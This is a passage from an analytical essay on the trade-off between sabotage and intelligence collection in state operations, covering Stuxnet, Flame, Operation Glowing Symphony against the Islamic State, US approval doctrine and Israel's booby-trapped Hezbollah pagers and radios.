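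Symantec traced 12,000 infections back to five organisations with a presence in Iran, which the attackers had targeted in waves between June 2009 and May 2010. Contractors could then carry the code into Natanz on their laptops and USB sticks. The wider spread made discovery more likely, but it also produced intelligence, because Stuxnet reported the names and addresses of infected computers to its operators. Langner suggests that the operators could have used these reports to learn which contractors worked at Natanz, who else those contractors worked for, and perhaps where Iran had hidden other nuclear sites.

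Langner's other, more speculative explanation is that new people took over the operation and cared more about experimenting with a new kind of weapon than about hiding it. Some of them may have seen an advantage in showing the world what the United States could do. Langner says it would be a stretch to conclude that they wanted the weapon to be discovered. The later versions still contained features meant to hide them, and the loss of a route into the plant can explain the change on its own.

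The attackers had also left the old valve attack in the 2009 code, switched off. This disabled code gave Langner his best evidence that Natanz was the target. He believes researchers might never have found the 2007 version without the 2009 one, which was easier to detect.

### Discovery in 2010

A small Belarusian antivirus company, VirusBlokAda, found Stuxnet in the summer of 2010. By then it had infected roughly 100,000 computers worldwide. Sanger's sources said a programming error had let Stuxnet spread from the centrifuge controls to an engineer's laptop, and then to other computers when the engineer connected the laptop to the internet. One briefer told President Barack Obama that the Israelis had probably modified the code, and Vice President Joe Biden said they had gone "too far".

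Langner says this cannot be right, because an infected controller held only the part of Stuxnet that attacked centrifuges, not the part that spread between computers. He says contractors infected their other customers, whose networks were linked to still more companies. The five organisations that Symantec identified fit his account well. If he is right, the spread looks like a predictable result of the new design and is harder to blame on one partner's mistake.

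Sources also differ on how long Stuxnet went unnoticed. Zero Day's figure of three years runs from the installation of the quiet version in 2007. Axelrod and Iliev say 17 months without giving a starting date, but they describe the attack on rotor speeds, so they must mean the later versions. The attackers compiled the oldest of these in June 2009, and Iranian officials publicly acknowledged an attack 17 months later, in November 2010. But the discovery in Belarus came only about a year after compilation. The quiet version went unnoticed for much longer, since Symantec did not identify the 2007 sample until early 2013.

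Stealth in the timing model was therefore partly the attackers' choice, and the quiet version deserves a higher rating than its successors.

Within days of the discovery, Obama asked advisers, "Should we shut this thing down?" They told him that nobody knew how much Iran understood about the code and that it was still causing havoc. He ordered the attacks to continue. Under the timing model, that is the right choice once persistence has collapsed. Security researchers were already taking Stuxnet apart, so stopping the attacks would have done little to preserve it.

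The president had less control than this account implies. According to Langner, once Stuxnet had infected a controller, the attackers could not remove it without calling Natanz with instructions. They could only stop sending new versions. In August 2010 Iran blocked the servers the attackers used to monitor and update the code, and the remaining copies ran on their own.

### A thousand centrifuges and a disputed delay

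Sanger's sources said that an attack a few weeks after the discovery disabled nearly 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges then spinning. A December 2010 report by the Institute for Science and International Security had given an earlier date. It found that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, which implied that they had broken. D'Ascanio (2015) excerpts the report in *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, a legal case study that borrows Sanger's title.

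The earlier date has better support. In November 2010 the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said Westerners had sent the virus "one year and several months ago". The latest version researchers have recovered also dates from April 2010, before the discovery, although others may be missing. If the institute is right, most of the known damage happened while Stuxnet was still secret, and Obama's decision to continue may have gained much less than the officials claimed.

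The cause of the breakages is uncertain. Iran's centrifuges often failed without sabotage, and Langner concedes that the problems could in theory have had another cause. Barzashka's *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) calls the evidence of Stuxnet's impact "circumstantial and inconclusive". But President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that malicious software had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges", so the dispute is mainly about scale.

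Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear program vary widely. Obama administration officials put the delay at 18 months to two years, and Langner also estimated two years. Axelrod and Iliev suggest about six months, because Stuxnet damaged only a fifth of the centrifuges and Iran seems to have repaired the damage within two months. Jon Lindsay, quoted by the Cato Institute, calls the result at best a "temporary slow-down" in enrichment. Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013.

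The stockpile might have grown faster without Stuxnet, so its growth does not show that the attack failed. But the broken centrifuges alone cannot explain a long delay. If a fifth of the plant stopped for two months, Iran lost at most about twelve days of production. Any longer delay must have come from other effects, such as centrifuges that ran badly before they broke, slower expansion, or the engineers' response to failures they could not explain. The officials' estimate also comes from the government that ran the operation and had reason to think well of it.

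A more destructive attack might not have achieved much more. Langner says Iran had about 5,000 spare centrifuges in the summer of 2010 and could make new ones on an industrial scale. An earthquake destroyed 4,000 centrifuges in Pakistan in 1981, but the country still built a bomb.

Barzashka goes further and argues that Stuxnet may have benefited Iran overall. Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran’s nuclear program* (2013) summarises her argument that the attack revealed otherwise hidden weaknesses, and that Iran afterwards ran more centrifuges and enriched uranium to higher levels. The first point is plausible, but the second is weaker because Iran had already planned to expand. Before the attacks began, Ahmadinejad had spoken of installing 50,000 centrifuges.

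### Flame and the attack on the oil ministry

Flame could record keystrokes, take pictures of the screen, switch on microphones and cameras, and collect data from nearby devices through Bluetooth. It posed as a routine Microsoft update and went undetected for several years. McDonald and colleagues found that the 2007 version of Stuxnet used parts of the same underlying software as Flame, and the Russian security company Kaspersky concluded that Flame had come first and helped its makers start on Stuxnet.

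In April 2012, a cyberattack on Iran's oil industry led technicians to cut the internet links of the oil ministry, the rigs and the main export terminal, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran tells of oil industry cyberattack* (2012). At the end of May, Iran identified the malware responsible as Flame. Iran's computer emergency team said Flame had evaded 43 antivirus products, but that the team now had tools to detect and remove it (Los Angeles Times, 2012).

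The Washington Post then published an explanation by Nakashima, Miller and Tate, *U.S., Israel developed Flame computer virus to slow Iranian nuclear efforts*. In the longer version, which the Daily Herald reprinted as *Officials*, several American and other Western officials said that Israel had carried out the April attack alone and had apparently surprised its American partners. The attack caused only minor disruption, but it led Iran to investigate and find Flame, and some American intelligence officials were dismayed.

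Iranian officials had already connected the trouble in the oil sector with Flame, which independently supports the claim that the trouble led to Flame's discovery. It is less clear that the attackers wiped data, as later accounts usually say. Iranian officials first spoke of stolen data, although Information Age's *US and Israel built Flame as well as Stuxnet* reports that the emergency team suspected Flame of causing "mass data loss". If Flame did the wiping, Israel used the shared spying tool for sabotage. Israel may instead have used another program, in which case investigators found Flame incidentally while looking into the attack.

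The claims that Israel acted alone and that the Americans did not expect it come only from the anonymous officials. The CIA, the NSA and the Israeli embassy declined to comment. American officials also had a motive to blame Israel, and they had earlier blamed it for Stuxnet's escape without support from the technical evidence. The Post's sources said that Flame was part of Olympic Games, while Sanger's said that it was not. It is plausible that Israel acted alone, and nothing published contradicts it, but nobody has confirmed it on the record.

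### Why one partner might strike alone

If the Post's account is right, one ally gained from the sabotage while both lost the intelligence. As with the disputes between agencies in the timing model, neither side necessarily made a mistake. Suppose listening through shared access is worth 1 per period to Israel and 2 to the United States, only Israel gains from sabotage, and the other numbers are unchanged.

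| Policy | Value to Israel | Value to the United States | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never sabotage | 3.57 | 7.14 | 10.71 |
| Israel sabotages at stakes of 4 or more | 6.52 | 2.17 | 8.70 |

Israel does best by striking at 4 or more, because most of the lost intelligence would have gone to the United States, but the two countries together do best if Israel never strikes. The United States would have to prevent the strike or offer Israel something worth more than the 2.95 it gains from striking.

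Either would have been difficult in 2012. The Americans had brought Israel into the programme partly to stop it from bombing Iran, so they could hardly punish Israel by shutting it out. Under the same conditions, a state that shares access with an ally should value it less than a sole owner would and expect to lose it sooner.

The Americans seem to have lost only part of their intelligence on Iran when Flame was discovered. Flame was at least five years old by then, and a former official told the Post that spying on the nuclear programme was already "way further down the road than this" and that other tools might still be working. But the discovery led Kaspersky to publicly link Flame to Stuxnet, which gave Iran and everyone else a better idea of who had made both.

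### Distrust of people and of machines

While Stuxnet was secret, it made Iranians doubt themselves. One participant told Sanger that the failures were meant to make the engineers "feel they were stupid". Iranian managers shut down whole groups of 164 centrifuges when a few broke, removed machines that had seemed to be working well, and fired people. They came to distrust their instruments so much that they posted staff inside the plant to radio back what they saw. The attackers learned some of this from intercepted messages, and international inspectors' cameras showed centrifuges leaving the plant. The attackers could learn more about the results from these sources than from Stuxnet itself.

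Vićić, Davis and Mehta (2025), in *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions*, model how such doubts might lead a government to abandon a project if sanctions make it expensive and repeated failures make success look unlikely. The effect fades as the government comes to expect sabotage, because it can then blame the failures on an enemy.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose Iran's leaders think their engineers are equally likely to be competent or incompetent. Competent engineers have a bad month 20 per cent of the time, and incompetent ones 60 per cent. After one bad month, leaders who ignore sabotage should lower their confidence that the engineers are competent from 50 to 25 per cent. Leaders who see an even chance that a saboteur was at work, and would have caused the failure however good the engineers were, should lower it only to about 43 per cent. If they are certain of this, their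 confidence should stay at 50 per cent.

Vićić and colleagues add that the saboteur may be unable to stop even when the attacks no longer help. If the attacks stop, a government that expects sabotage will see its centrifuges running well, conclude that its engineers are succeeding despite sabotage, and pursue the project more boldly.

Zero Day describes an opposite effect, in which the discovery gave Iranian engineers reason to suspect sabotage behind every glitch, so Stuxnet could keep slowing them down without doing further damage. Both effects can occur together, with leaders regaining confidence in their engineers while the engineers spend more time checking machines they trust less.

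It is hard to say how much this lasting suspicion harmed Iran. The best evidence of distrust, the staff with radios, concerns the period before Iran knew what was wrong. Afterwards, suspicion would have wasted engineers' time when a part was just faulty, but it would also have helped them find real sabotage. Iran's discovery of Flame suggests that this help mattered, since Iranian investigators treated trouble in the oil sector as a possible attack and found a spying tool that commercial products had missed.

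### Iranian attacks abroad

Iran announced a military cyber unit in 2011, the year after Stuxnet's discovery. In June 2012, Sanger saw "scant evidence" that Iran had begun to strike back. That August, a cyberattack hit 30,000 workstations at the oil company Saudi Aramco. Axelrod and Iliev say it did not reach critical equipment, which was on separate networks, and the clean-up took only days. Mistakes in the code suggested haste, and they think Iran wanted to show audiences at home and abroad that it was not passive.

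They present the attack as part of a wave that followed Stuxnet, but an attack on Iran's own oil industry only four months earlier is at least as likely a trigger. Revenge for Stuxnet does not explain as well why Iran chose an oil company or waited two years. Iran could have had both motives, and no Iranian official has explained the decision.

Axelrod and Iliev argue that the planners of Stuxnet should have considered the harm of breaking a precedent against industrial sabotage, and probably gave it too little weight because they did not expect the code to spread beyond its target. According to Sanger, Obama did worry about this, and repeatedly warned aides that if the United States admitted using cyberweapons, other countries, terrorists or hackers could use the admission to justify their own attacks.

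## US agencies and the Islamic State's networks, 2016

In November 2016 US Cyber Command, the part of the military that attacks and defends computer networks, began locking the Islamic State's propagandists out of their online accounts. The operation, called Glowing Symphony, targeted accounts and servers and involved no rigged hardware, but its declassified records show how American agencies argue when one wants to shut down a network that another is watching.

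### The gain/loss assessment

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Cyberspace Operations* (2018) sets out the military's rule for such conflicts. Before acting in networks outside American control, a commander had to do an intelligence gain/loss assessment "to the maximum extent practicable", because the action might expose intelligence sources and methods. The commander then weighed the operation's risks against reaching the same objective another way.

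Comparing a cyberattack with other methods can change the answer. If an air strike would silence a transmitter without revealing that anyone had been listening to it, the gain from a cyberattack is only its advantage over the strike, such as fewer deaths. The stakes (s) in the timing model should therefore be the advantage over the next-best method, which may be much smaller than the target's value.

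The rule gives no formula for weighing gains against losses, and the commander who wants the operation does the weighing. The word "practicable" also gives a commander who is short of time some discretion. As a check on the commander, the doctrine told cyber forces to coordinate with the intelligence agencies whenever they tried to gain access to a target, partly so that gain/loss concerns would come up early. It warned that other agencies and allied services working in the same networks complicate the assessment, presumably because a commander may not know what each of them could lose.

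The same reasoning applies to defence. According to the doctrine, when an intruder gets into the military's own networks, weighing the gains and losses may favour watching the intruder carefully and limiting the damage before closing the way in.

The Joint Chiefs had kept the previous edition, from 2013, classified, but the gain/loss assessment was already in use by 2016. According to U.S. Cyber Command's *USCYBERCOM 30-Day Assessment of Operation Glowing Symphony*, each attack mission needed one, along with a political and military assessment, a legal review and a concept of operations. Planners also had to clear their targets under a three-party agreement from the 2000s that covered both attacking computers and spying through them. The State Department, the Justice Department, the FBI, the CIA and the NSA all took part in coordinating Glowing Symphony. An agency could formally object, or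 "non-concur", which sent the dispute to more senior officials.

### The Saudi–CIA website of 2008

Eight years earlier, a similar argument had ended with the US military destroying a CIA source, an online forum for extremists that the agency and the Saudi government had set up and secretly monitored. The Washington Post's *Dismantling of Saudi-CIA Web site illustrates need for clearer cyberwar policies* (2010) reported that by early 2008 American commanders believed extremists were using the forum to plan attacks on US forces in Iraq.

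*For cyberwarriors, murky terrain*, NBC News Clone's rewritten copy of the Post's story, details the arguments for and against taking down the forum. Saudi intelligence had used it to arrest some extremists before they could strike. But dozens of Saudi fighters were entering Iraq every month, and General Ray Odierno, the top American commander there, asked for the forum to be taken down. A task force from the Pentagon, the Justice Department, the CIA, the National Security Council and the office of the Director of National Intelligence debated his request.

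The CIA warned that the United States would lose intelligence and damage its relations with friendly services, and that the extremists would move to other sites. It also disputed that fighters were using the forum to get into Iraq. The military replied that soldiers were dying, and a former official recalled that this was very hard to argue against.

The task force also had to decide whether the operation was a covert action, which would have required informing the intelligence committees of Congress, or a traditional military activity, which would not. The officials treated it as military and went ahead.

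The attack brought down the forum and disrupted more than 300 servers in Saudi Arabia, Germany and Texas, although most of the task force had expected little damage elsewhere. Some Saudi officials had known about the plan, but several princes were furious at losing the source. An American counterterrorism official later said that everything the CIA had warned of had happened, though that official clearly sympathised with the CIA. The loss of intelligence is still better documented than the gain, because nothing published shows whether fewer fighters reached Iraq afterwards.

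The NSA supported the attack, although it is also an intelligence agency. It had less to lose because the forum belonged to the CIA and the Saudis, and its director, Keith Alexander, oversaw the military operation. An agency's position may therefore depend more on whether its own source is at risk than on whether it is an intelligence agency.

The CIA won a comparable dispute over a military plan to disrupt an al-Qaeda magazine. According to press reports quoted in Investigative Project on Terrorism's *Hacking Terrorist Websites Commonplace*, the agency argued that the attack would expose its methods and interrupt an important source of intelligence. As with Flame, the CIA's objection did not stop an ally from acting. British intelligence was already hacking the magazine, and al-Qaeda needed nearly two weeks to release a corrected version.

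### Planning Glowing Symphony

In May 2016 the military ordered the creation of Joint Task Force ARES, a unit for attacking the Islamic State's networks, computers and phones. Martelle (2018), in *Joint Task Force ARES and Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY*, reconstructs the planning from declassified orders. Defense Secretary Ash Carter was pressing Cyber Command to do more against the group. Cyber Command had a detailed concept by 12 September, and the Pentagon wanted to begin the operation at the end of that month.

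In 2016, US Cyber Command tried to stop the Islamic State from producing and distributing propaganda online. Nakashima (2017), in *U.S. military cyber operation to attack ISIS last year sparked heated debate*, reports that Cyber Command obtained the passwords to administrators' accounts, then changed them, deleted material such as battlefield videos and shut the propagandists out. A spy could have used the same passwords to read the accounts secretly.

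Before the launch, Cyber Command briefed the Pentagon's policy office and the State Department, and held a planning conference that resolved some of the other agencies' concerns. A targeting board confirmed that the Islamic State was a valid military target. Some agencies still refused to agree to the operation. Admiral Michael Rogers, who headed both Cyber Command and the NSA, tried to settle the disagreements with their leaders and referred the rest to Carter.

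Carter had pressed for the campaign himself, so he was not a neutral judge. The dispute went to a series of meetings of deputy agency heads and then of cabinet members, who changed the plan before Carter approved it. The order authorising the operation is dated 8 November, nearly six weeks after the Pentagon had intended to start.

It isn't clear how much of that time was due to the objections. The planners were still presenting a progress review on 7 October, so they may not have been fully ready in September. According to the 30-day assessment, the time needed to resolve the objections prevented the command from doing something, blacked out by the censors, "as originally designed", but the solution preserved the timing and tempo needed for the desired effect.

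Delay can set back an operation when its target keeps changing. If each stolen password had a 95 per cent chance of still working a week later, only about 74 per cent would work after six weeks, and planners would have to find replacements for the rest while the agencies argued. But if the agencies were reading the accounts, they would also have had six more weeks of intelligence from them.

### Lost intelligence and uninformed allies

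The agencies objected that the attack would destroy sources of intelligence, and that the United States would be interfering with servers in friendly countries without telling them. Later accounts often treat these two objections as one.

Much more is public about the second question, whether to notify other governments. The Pentagon had listed about 35 countries outside Iraq and Syria that might be hosting the group's material. CIA Director John Brennan, Secretary of State John Kerry, FBI Director James Comey and Director of National Intelligence James Clapper all argued for notifying the governments concerned, especially allies. Germany was the most sensitive case because the United States had spied on Angela Merkel's phone.

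Carter, Rogers and General Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, replied that existing authority did not require notice and that nobody else's systems would be harmed. They also feared a leak that would warn the Islamic State and help other adversaries discover Cyber Command's capabilities. A warning was a real danger because the group could have changed its passwords. The concern about capabilities is less convincing, since a former defence official told Nakashima that the job "didn't require exquisite tools".

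The United States eventually notified about 15 countries and acted in only five or six. The 2008 attack helps explain why the other agencies insisted on notifying them. The Pentagon had expected little collateral damage then too, but American officials later had to placate both the Saudis and the Germans.

The evidence about lost intelligence is thinner. *How a Military Cyber Operation to Disrupt Islamic State Spurred a Debate* (Volz, 2020) quotes a former official who called some of the disagreement "a classic debate of collect vs destroy". The official said the question was how wide the operation should be, not whether to carry it out. Other former officials worried that the takedowns would undermine allied efforts to gather information quietly. But censors removed the substance of the formal objections, so nobody outside the government can say which agency wanted to protect which accounts,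 or what it was learning from them.

The two objections overlapped because friendly governments also supplied intelligence. A German service that felt deceived might share less about suspects in Germany. But the remedies differed, since the United States could satisfy an ally by calling to notify it, while an agency reading a particular account could keep its source only if Cyber Command left that account alone. Notifying allies could even make the intelligence problem worse, because each additional government that knew about the operation might leak it.

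According to a heavily redacted passage in the 30-day assessment, Cyber Command was still studying how far an adversary had "exploited this opportunity". The redactions hide both the opportunity and the adversary, which may have been the Islamic State, as CyberScoop's *Top Secret documents show Cyber Command's growing pains* assumes, or another country. If the notifications had tipped somebody off, the Pentagon would have been right about leaks, but the public text does not establish that they did.

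### Two verdicts on the same campaign

Takedowns began in November and continued into the new year. In its 30-day assessment, completed in mid-December, Cyber Command judged that the operation had "successfully contested" the group online by making it use up time and resources. It admitted that some effects were temporary and that the full impact was hard to measure. At about the same time, American intelligence officers concluded that the effect was short-lived at best, because the group restored its material or moved it to new servers.

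A former defence official told Nakashima that Cyber Command counted a temporary disruption as a success, while the intelligence analysts wanted proof that the effect had lasted. A brief disruption can be worthwhile if soldiers need it only for the hours of an assault, and Cyber Command was coordinating some of its work with the offensive to retake Mosul. For a campaign against propaganda, the analysts' test seems fairer, because a video that returns two days later can still recruit people.

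U.S. Cyber Command's *USCYBERCOM 120-Day Assessment of Operation Glowing Symphony* was again positive. It says that joint work with other agencies led to a significant reduction, but what was reduced is redacted. It also acknowledges that the Islamic State kept distributing its media. The command wrote these reviews of its own largest operation while it was asking for permission to do more.

Outside evidence doesn't settle the matter either. Martelle points to a study by Audrey Alexander, a researcher at George Washington University, in which English-language extremist activity on Twitter dropped sharply in November 2016 and did not recover as it had after earlier falls. The timing fits Glowing Symphony, but the group was also losing territory and people. The terrorism researcher Evan Kohlmann saw propaganda releases start to dip in mid-October, before the operation began, so the operation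 cannot have started the decline. He noted that many of the group's media staff had been killed or wounded. Rita Katz, who runs a company that tracks extremist groups online, said that the group's main propaganda channel, on the messaging service Telegram, had not been significantly disrupted.

The attack also produced intelligence. All the American intelligence agencies had prepared to watch the militants' reactions, and intercepted conversations showed that some militants had no idea what was happening to their platforms. Cyber Command copied more data from the servers than it could store and process. In the timing model, a period of sabotage brings in no intelligence. That is too pessimistic for an attacker who can copy the files before deleting them, because such an attacker loses only what the owners would have written later.

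Sabotage can expose targets that eavesdropping would have missed. Martelle cites the American general Stephen Townsend's account of an attack on communications at an Islamic State headquarters in Iraq. The group's leaders moved to their backup command posts, revealing the locations of the posts, which American forces then struck.

### Carter's complaint

In October 2017, after leaving office, Carter wrote that Cyber Command "never really produced any effective cyber weapons or techniques" against the Islamic State. When it did produce something useful, he said, the intelligence agencies tended to delay or block it to protect their collection. He would have understood this if the military had been getting a steady flow of intelligence it could act on, "but we weren't."

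If Carter was right, the agencies were protecting accounts that yielded little intelligence, which is a good reason to attack under the timing model. As with Crypto AG, an agency that asks to delay an attack should be able to show something it has gained by waiting.

But if most of Cyber Command's tools were ineffective, as Carter complained, the agencies did little harm by delaying them. As defence secretary, Carter also judged the intelligence by its use to military commanders. An account that never helped a pilot find a target might still have helped the FBI identify a recruit in the United States or helped a European service prevent a bombing.

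The Cipher Brief's *Cyber Warriors and Cyber Spies Struggle to Strike Balance* illustrates the agencies' case with the hunt for Osama bin Laden. American officials found his courier, Abu Ahmed al-Kuwaiti, and could have captured or killed him. Instead, they followed him to the house in Abbottabad where bin Laden was living. The article adds that an easily detected attack may expose methods that work against the Islamic State's other computers.

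The bin Laden case shows only that waiting sometimes works. It is famous because it succeeded, and a case in which the CIA watched a courier for years and learned nothing would not have become famous. An agency can fairly cite it against a rule of attacking at every opportunity, but it is little help in judging whether any particular Islamic State account was worth keeping.

At a conference soon after Carter's article appeared, two officers involved in the campaign avoided contradicting him. Colonel Todd Stratton told Federal Times that the tension over gain and loss was "healthy in a lot of ways", because there is a time to kill an enemy and a time to learn more about him. Brigadier General Timothy Haugh, Cyber Command's director of intelligence, said that the decisions had become more transparent and now took everybody's views into account. Neither said what the agencies had learned from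 the accounts they had protected, and Carter's complaint can't be judged without that information.

### Bias on both sides

A commander sees the harm an enemy network is doing now and has to answer for the casualties, while the intelligence that an attack destroys would mostly have gone to other people, possibly years later. Boston University's *U.S. cyberattacks CIA Web site* reports that Joseph Wippl, a CIA operations officer for 30 years, said after the 2008 case that the military "will always expose any clandestine operation" if American lives could be in danger. Wippl was describing the military from a CIA officer's perspective, but the task force's debate in 2008 supports his view.

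Cyber Command had another reason to favour action. It had existed only since 2009, its superiors were disappointed in it, and a large operation would show that it could contribute to a war. A senior defence official defended Glowing Symphony partly by saying how much the command had learned in the first few months. Those lessons may have improved later operations, but the command would have benefited from them even if the Islamic State had restored every file by the next morning.

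Intelligence agencies, by contrast, tend to prefer keeping their access to a network over attacking it. An agency that has spent years getting into a network knows what it would lose in an attack, while the lives an attack might save are uncertain and will not count in the agency's results. The commander also has to rely on the agency's estimate of a secret source's value, and has good reason to suspect that the estimate is too high.

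### One head for the NSA and Cyber Command

Putting the same person in charge of both organisations is one way to make somebody consider both losses. The director of the NSA has also led Cyber Command since its early days. The arrangement also helped the young command, which borrowed the NSA's staff, equipment and expertise, and relied on the agency to map the networks the command wanted to attack. The two organisations set up the task force against the Islamic State together, according to WNYC's *How The U.S. Hacked ISIS*.

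In principle, a shared leader can also settle disputes faster and more sensibly. If Cyber Command wants to attack a server that the NSA is reading, the director is responsible both for any intelligence lost by attacking and for the consequences of not attacking. Separate leaders would each have reason to consider only their own organization's interests. The former Pentagon official Michael Sulmeyer feared that an independent NSA might concentrate on its own work and give Cyber Command less help.

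The same arrangement can hide a bad decision, because a director who favours one organisation can overrule the other before anybody outside hears the objection. The two organisations also have different legal powers and answer to different committees in Congress. For example, the law forbids the NSA to carry out attacks, while Cyber Command exists partly to do so. A president who wants visible results can press the director to attack, with no separate head of the NSA to explain what the country would lose.

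The 2008 and 2016 cases also show that one leader can settle little alone, since the most prominent objections in both came from agencies that the NSA director did not control. Rogers could reconcile the interests of the NSA and Cyber Command, but he could not decide for the CIA, the FBI or the State Department. Splitting his job in two would not have removed their objections, and the NSA might have objected too.

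When The Cipher Brief's article appeared in 2017, most experts apparently thought a split between the NSA and Cyber Command was inevitable and imminent. The two had still not split by September 2026. *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026) reports that General Joshua Rudd led both and was rapidly reorganising the NSA, mainly to get intelligence to battlefields sooner. The NSA had also recently revived Tailored Access Operations, the hacking unit behind the intercepted routers, and planned to place it in a centre for global intelligence. It was still unclear how the changes would affect the NSA's relations with Cyber Command.

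### Approval rules since 2012

Glowing Symphony went through the approval process of Presidential Policy Directive 20, which President Barack Obama signed in 2012. The directive required extensive consultation between agencies before the Pentagon could carry out an offensive cyber operation. In its 30-day review, Cyber Command complained that the process could not meet the demand for "speed, scale, and scope" and that meetings and briefings had taken up much of its staff's time.

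In a later, more pointed assessment, Cyber Command wrote that its ability to challenge the Islamic State would remain limited without significant policy changes from the Pentagon. It also wanted to revise the three-party agreement on clearing targets, which it said placed unnecessary restrictions on commanders. But it reported that the procedures for avoiding clashes with other agencies had "worked well" since the launch. Getting the first approval had apparently been the hardest part, and the military, which expected to run many such operations, did not want to repeat that process each time.

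Officials told Volz that frustration over Glowing Symphony helped persuade the Trump administration to change the rules. In 2018 National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 replaced Obama's directive and reduced review by other agencies. Officials called the new process much faster and said it had brought operational success, though they were judging a system that gave them more freedom. By 2020 commanders were following a process that "defaults toward action", according to a general quoted in C4ISRNET's *What new documents reveal about Cyber Command's biggest operation*.

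A default matters most when the evidence is poor, as it usually is in these disputes. Under the old rules, an agency could hold up an attack while officials discussed it, even if it could not fully explain the value of its secret source. If the process favours action, the agency has to persuade somebody quickly and may have to reveal more about its source to do so. Faster approval also makes it less likely that a password or software flaw will stop working during the debate. The change therefore suits short-lived access, such as stolen passwords, better than access that could have produced intelligence for years.

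In September 2026 the Pentagon was preparing a new cyber strategy. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* that officials had described a plan emphasising offensive operations, AI and closer ties with industry. More offensive operations would mean more gain/loss decisions about whether to attack a network or keep spying on it, and less time for an intelligence agency to argue over each one.

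## Hezbollah's radios and pagers

For about nine years Israel had secret access to two-way radios used by Hezbollah, the Iran-backed Lebanese armed group and political party. The radios let Israel listen to the group and also contained explosives. On 17 September 2024 Israel detonated thousands of pagers it had sold to Hezbollah more recently, and the next day it detonated the radios.

In the American disputes over extremist websites, commanders wanted to attack and the agencies whose sources were at risk objected. In Israel, Mossad, the intelligence service that had planted the devices, wanted to use them, while the defence minister and the head of the army reportedly did not.

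Almost all the public evidence comes from Israelis, and several of those who took part have been arguing over who deserves credit. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu dismissed his defence minister, Yoav Gallant, in November 2024, and the two have since publicly disputed the operation's timing. Claims they agree on deserve more trust than claims only one of them makes.

### One device for listening, one for attack

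Mossad began getting the radios into Lebanon in 2015, according to The Washington Post. The radios gave Israel complete access to Hezbollah's communications, and until 2024 the Israelis only listened, keeping the explosives in reserve for a crisis. A book extract in The Jerusalem Post also describes the radios as both a surveillance tool and a "judgment day" weapon for a general war.

According to the same extract, Hezbollah's fighters were supposed to carry the radios only in wartime or on exercises. On most days the radios sat idle in barracks, where they can't have picked up much. Neither account gives an example of what Israel learned from them.

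Mossad came up with the idea for the pagers in 2022 because it wanted a device that Hezbollah's members would always have with them. Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, had warned his followers that Israel was using their mobile phones to spy on them. Pagers seemed safe because they can receive messages without revealing the user's location. The Taiwanese company whose brand was on the pagers didn't know about the plot, and neither did the saleswoman who recommended them to Hezbollah.

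The first 500 pagers reached Lebanon a few weeks before October 2023. Hezbollah began handing them out in February 2024 and, according to The Jerusalem Post, was still doing so the day before the attack. By then it had about 5,000.

None of these accounts mentions listening through the pagers, so the value of collection (c) in the timing model was close to zero for them. Israel could therefore gain from waiting only if more pagers came into use or a better occasion arose. For the radios, c was positive but perhaps small.

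The radios also show how hard it can be to tell what an implant is for. A Hezbollah technician who discovered that a radio was transmitting to Israel would have correctly concluded that Israel was spying, but might not have checked the radio for explosives.

### The rejected strike of October 2023

Gallant says that he proposed using the radios on 11 October 2023, four days after Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza. L'Orient Today reports that under the plan, Israel would have killed Nasrallah and also "between 12,000 and 15,000" fighters through the radios in their combat vests.

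Washington Examiner's *Netanyahu and Gallant spar over Hezbollah pager operation* (2025) gives Gallant's account of the refusal. Gallant says he telephoned Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, at Netanyahu's request and received "an absolute 'no'". Netanyahu then pointed to the buildings outside his window and said Hezbollah would destroy them all with whatever weapons it had left.

Netanyahu has defended the decision to wait, saying in The Jerusalem Post that Israel would have "drowned" in a war on two fronts. The newspaper also reports that the army's high command recommended a major strike on Hezbollah at the time. There is therefore good evidence that the strike was proposed, but its likely results are disputed.

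Those results depended on where the radios were. Gallant says that the "overwhelming majority" were in warehouses when Israel detonated them in 2024. The casualty figures fit his account. According to the book extract, the pagers killed or wounded some 3,500 Hezbollah operatives, while the second day's explosions wounded about 500. Since Hezbollah had about 5,000 pagers and more than 15,000 radios, that is roughly 70 casualties per 100 pagers and three per 100 radios.

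But the radios may have been in storage in October 2023 too. Mossad's director, David Barnea, said most of them were, in a speech reported in Eichner's *Mossad head speaks for first time about Hezbollah pager operation*. Gallant's own plan, in L'Orient Today's summary, concerned fighters who "were to wear" the vests, which suggests he expected Hezbollah to mobilise first.

If Gallant is right about 2023, Israel lost its best chance to cripple Hezbollah at the start of the war by waiting. Rocket fire continued for 11 months, and 80,000 residents of northern Israel had to leave their homes. But an attack in 2023 would have caused 15,000 casualties only if nearly every radio had been on a fighter's chest. If Barnea is right, Israel lost much less by waiting, and by September 2024 it could detonate ten times as many pagers and twice as many radios. Netanyahu says at most 150 pagers would have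 exploded in October 2023.

There is good evidence that radios were in storage in 2024, but no published source establishes where they were a year earlier. Nobody outside the Israeli government can therefore say how much Israel lost by the delay.

A more basic problem was that the radios would do the most damage after Hezbollah had mobilised for war, but a surprise attack would come before that. To get the most from them, Israel would have had to start the war some other way and hope that nobody found the explosives before the fighters put on their vests.

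Gadi Eisenkot, a former army chief who sat in Netanyahu's war cabinet, says he too pressed for an earlier attack. Naharnet's *Eisenkot claims worked on attack '50 times bigger' than pagers operation* (2026) reports that he urged Netanyahu to move against Hezbollah about a month and a half after the first Gaza truce ended, using a plan he had developed with Mossad a decade before. Eisenkot was Netanyahu's main election rival when he said this. He says written records support him, but they are not public, and he did not explain what "50 times" measured.

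### Killing to protect a secret

In the first week of August 2024, Israel learned that a Hezbollah member was suspicious of the pagers. Israel killed him and arranged the attack so that Hezbollah would think it was aimed at somebody else and he had died by chance, according to *How Israel assassinated the Hezbollah operative who uncovered the pager plot* (Cregor, 2026). The account is based on an interview with Gallant that the military censor held back until September 2026.

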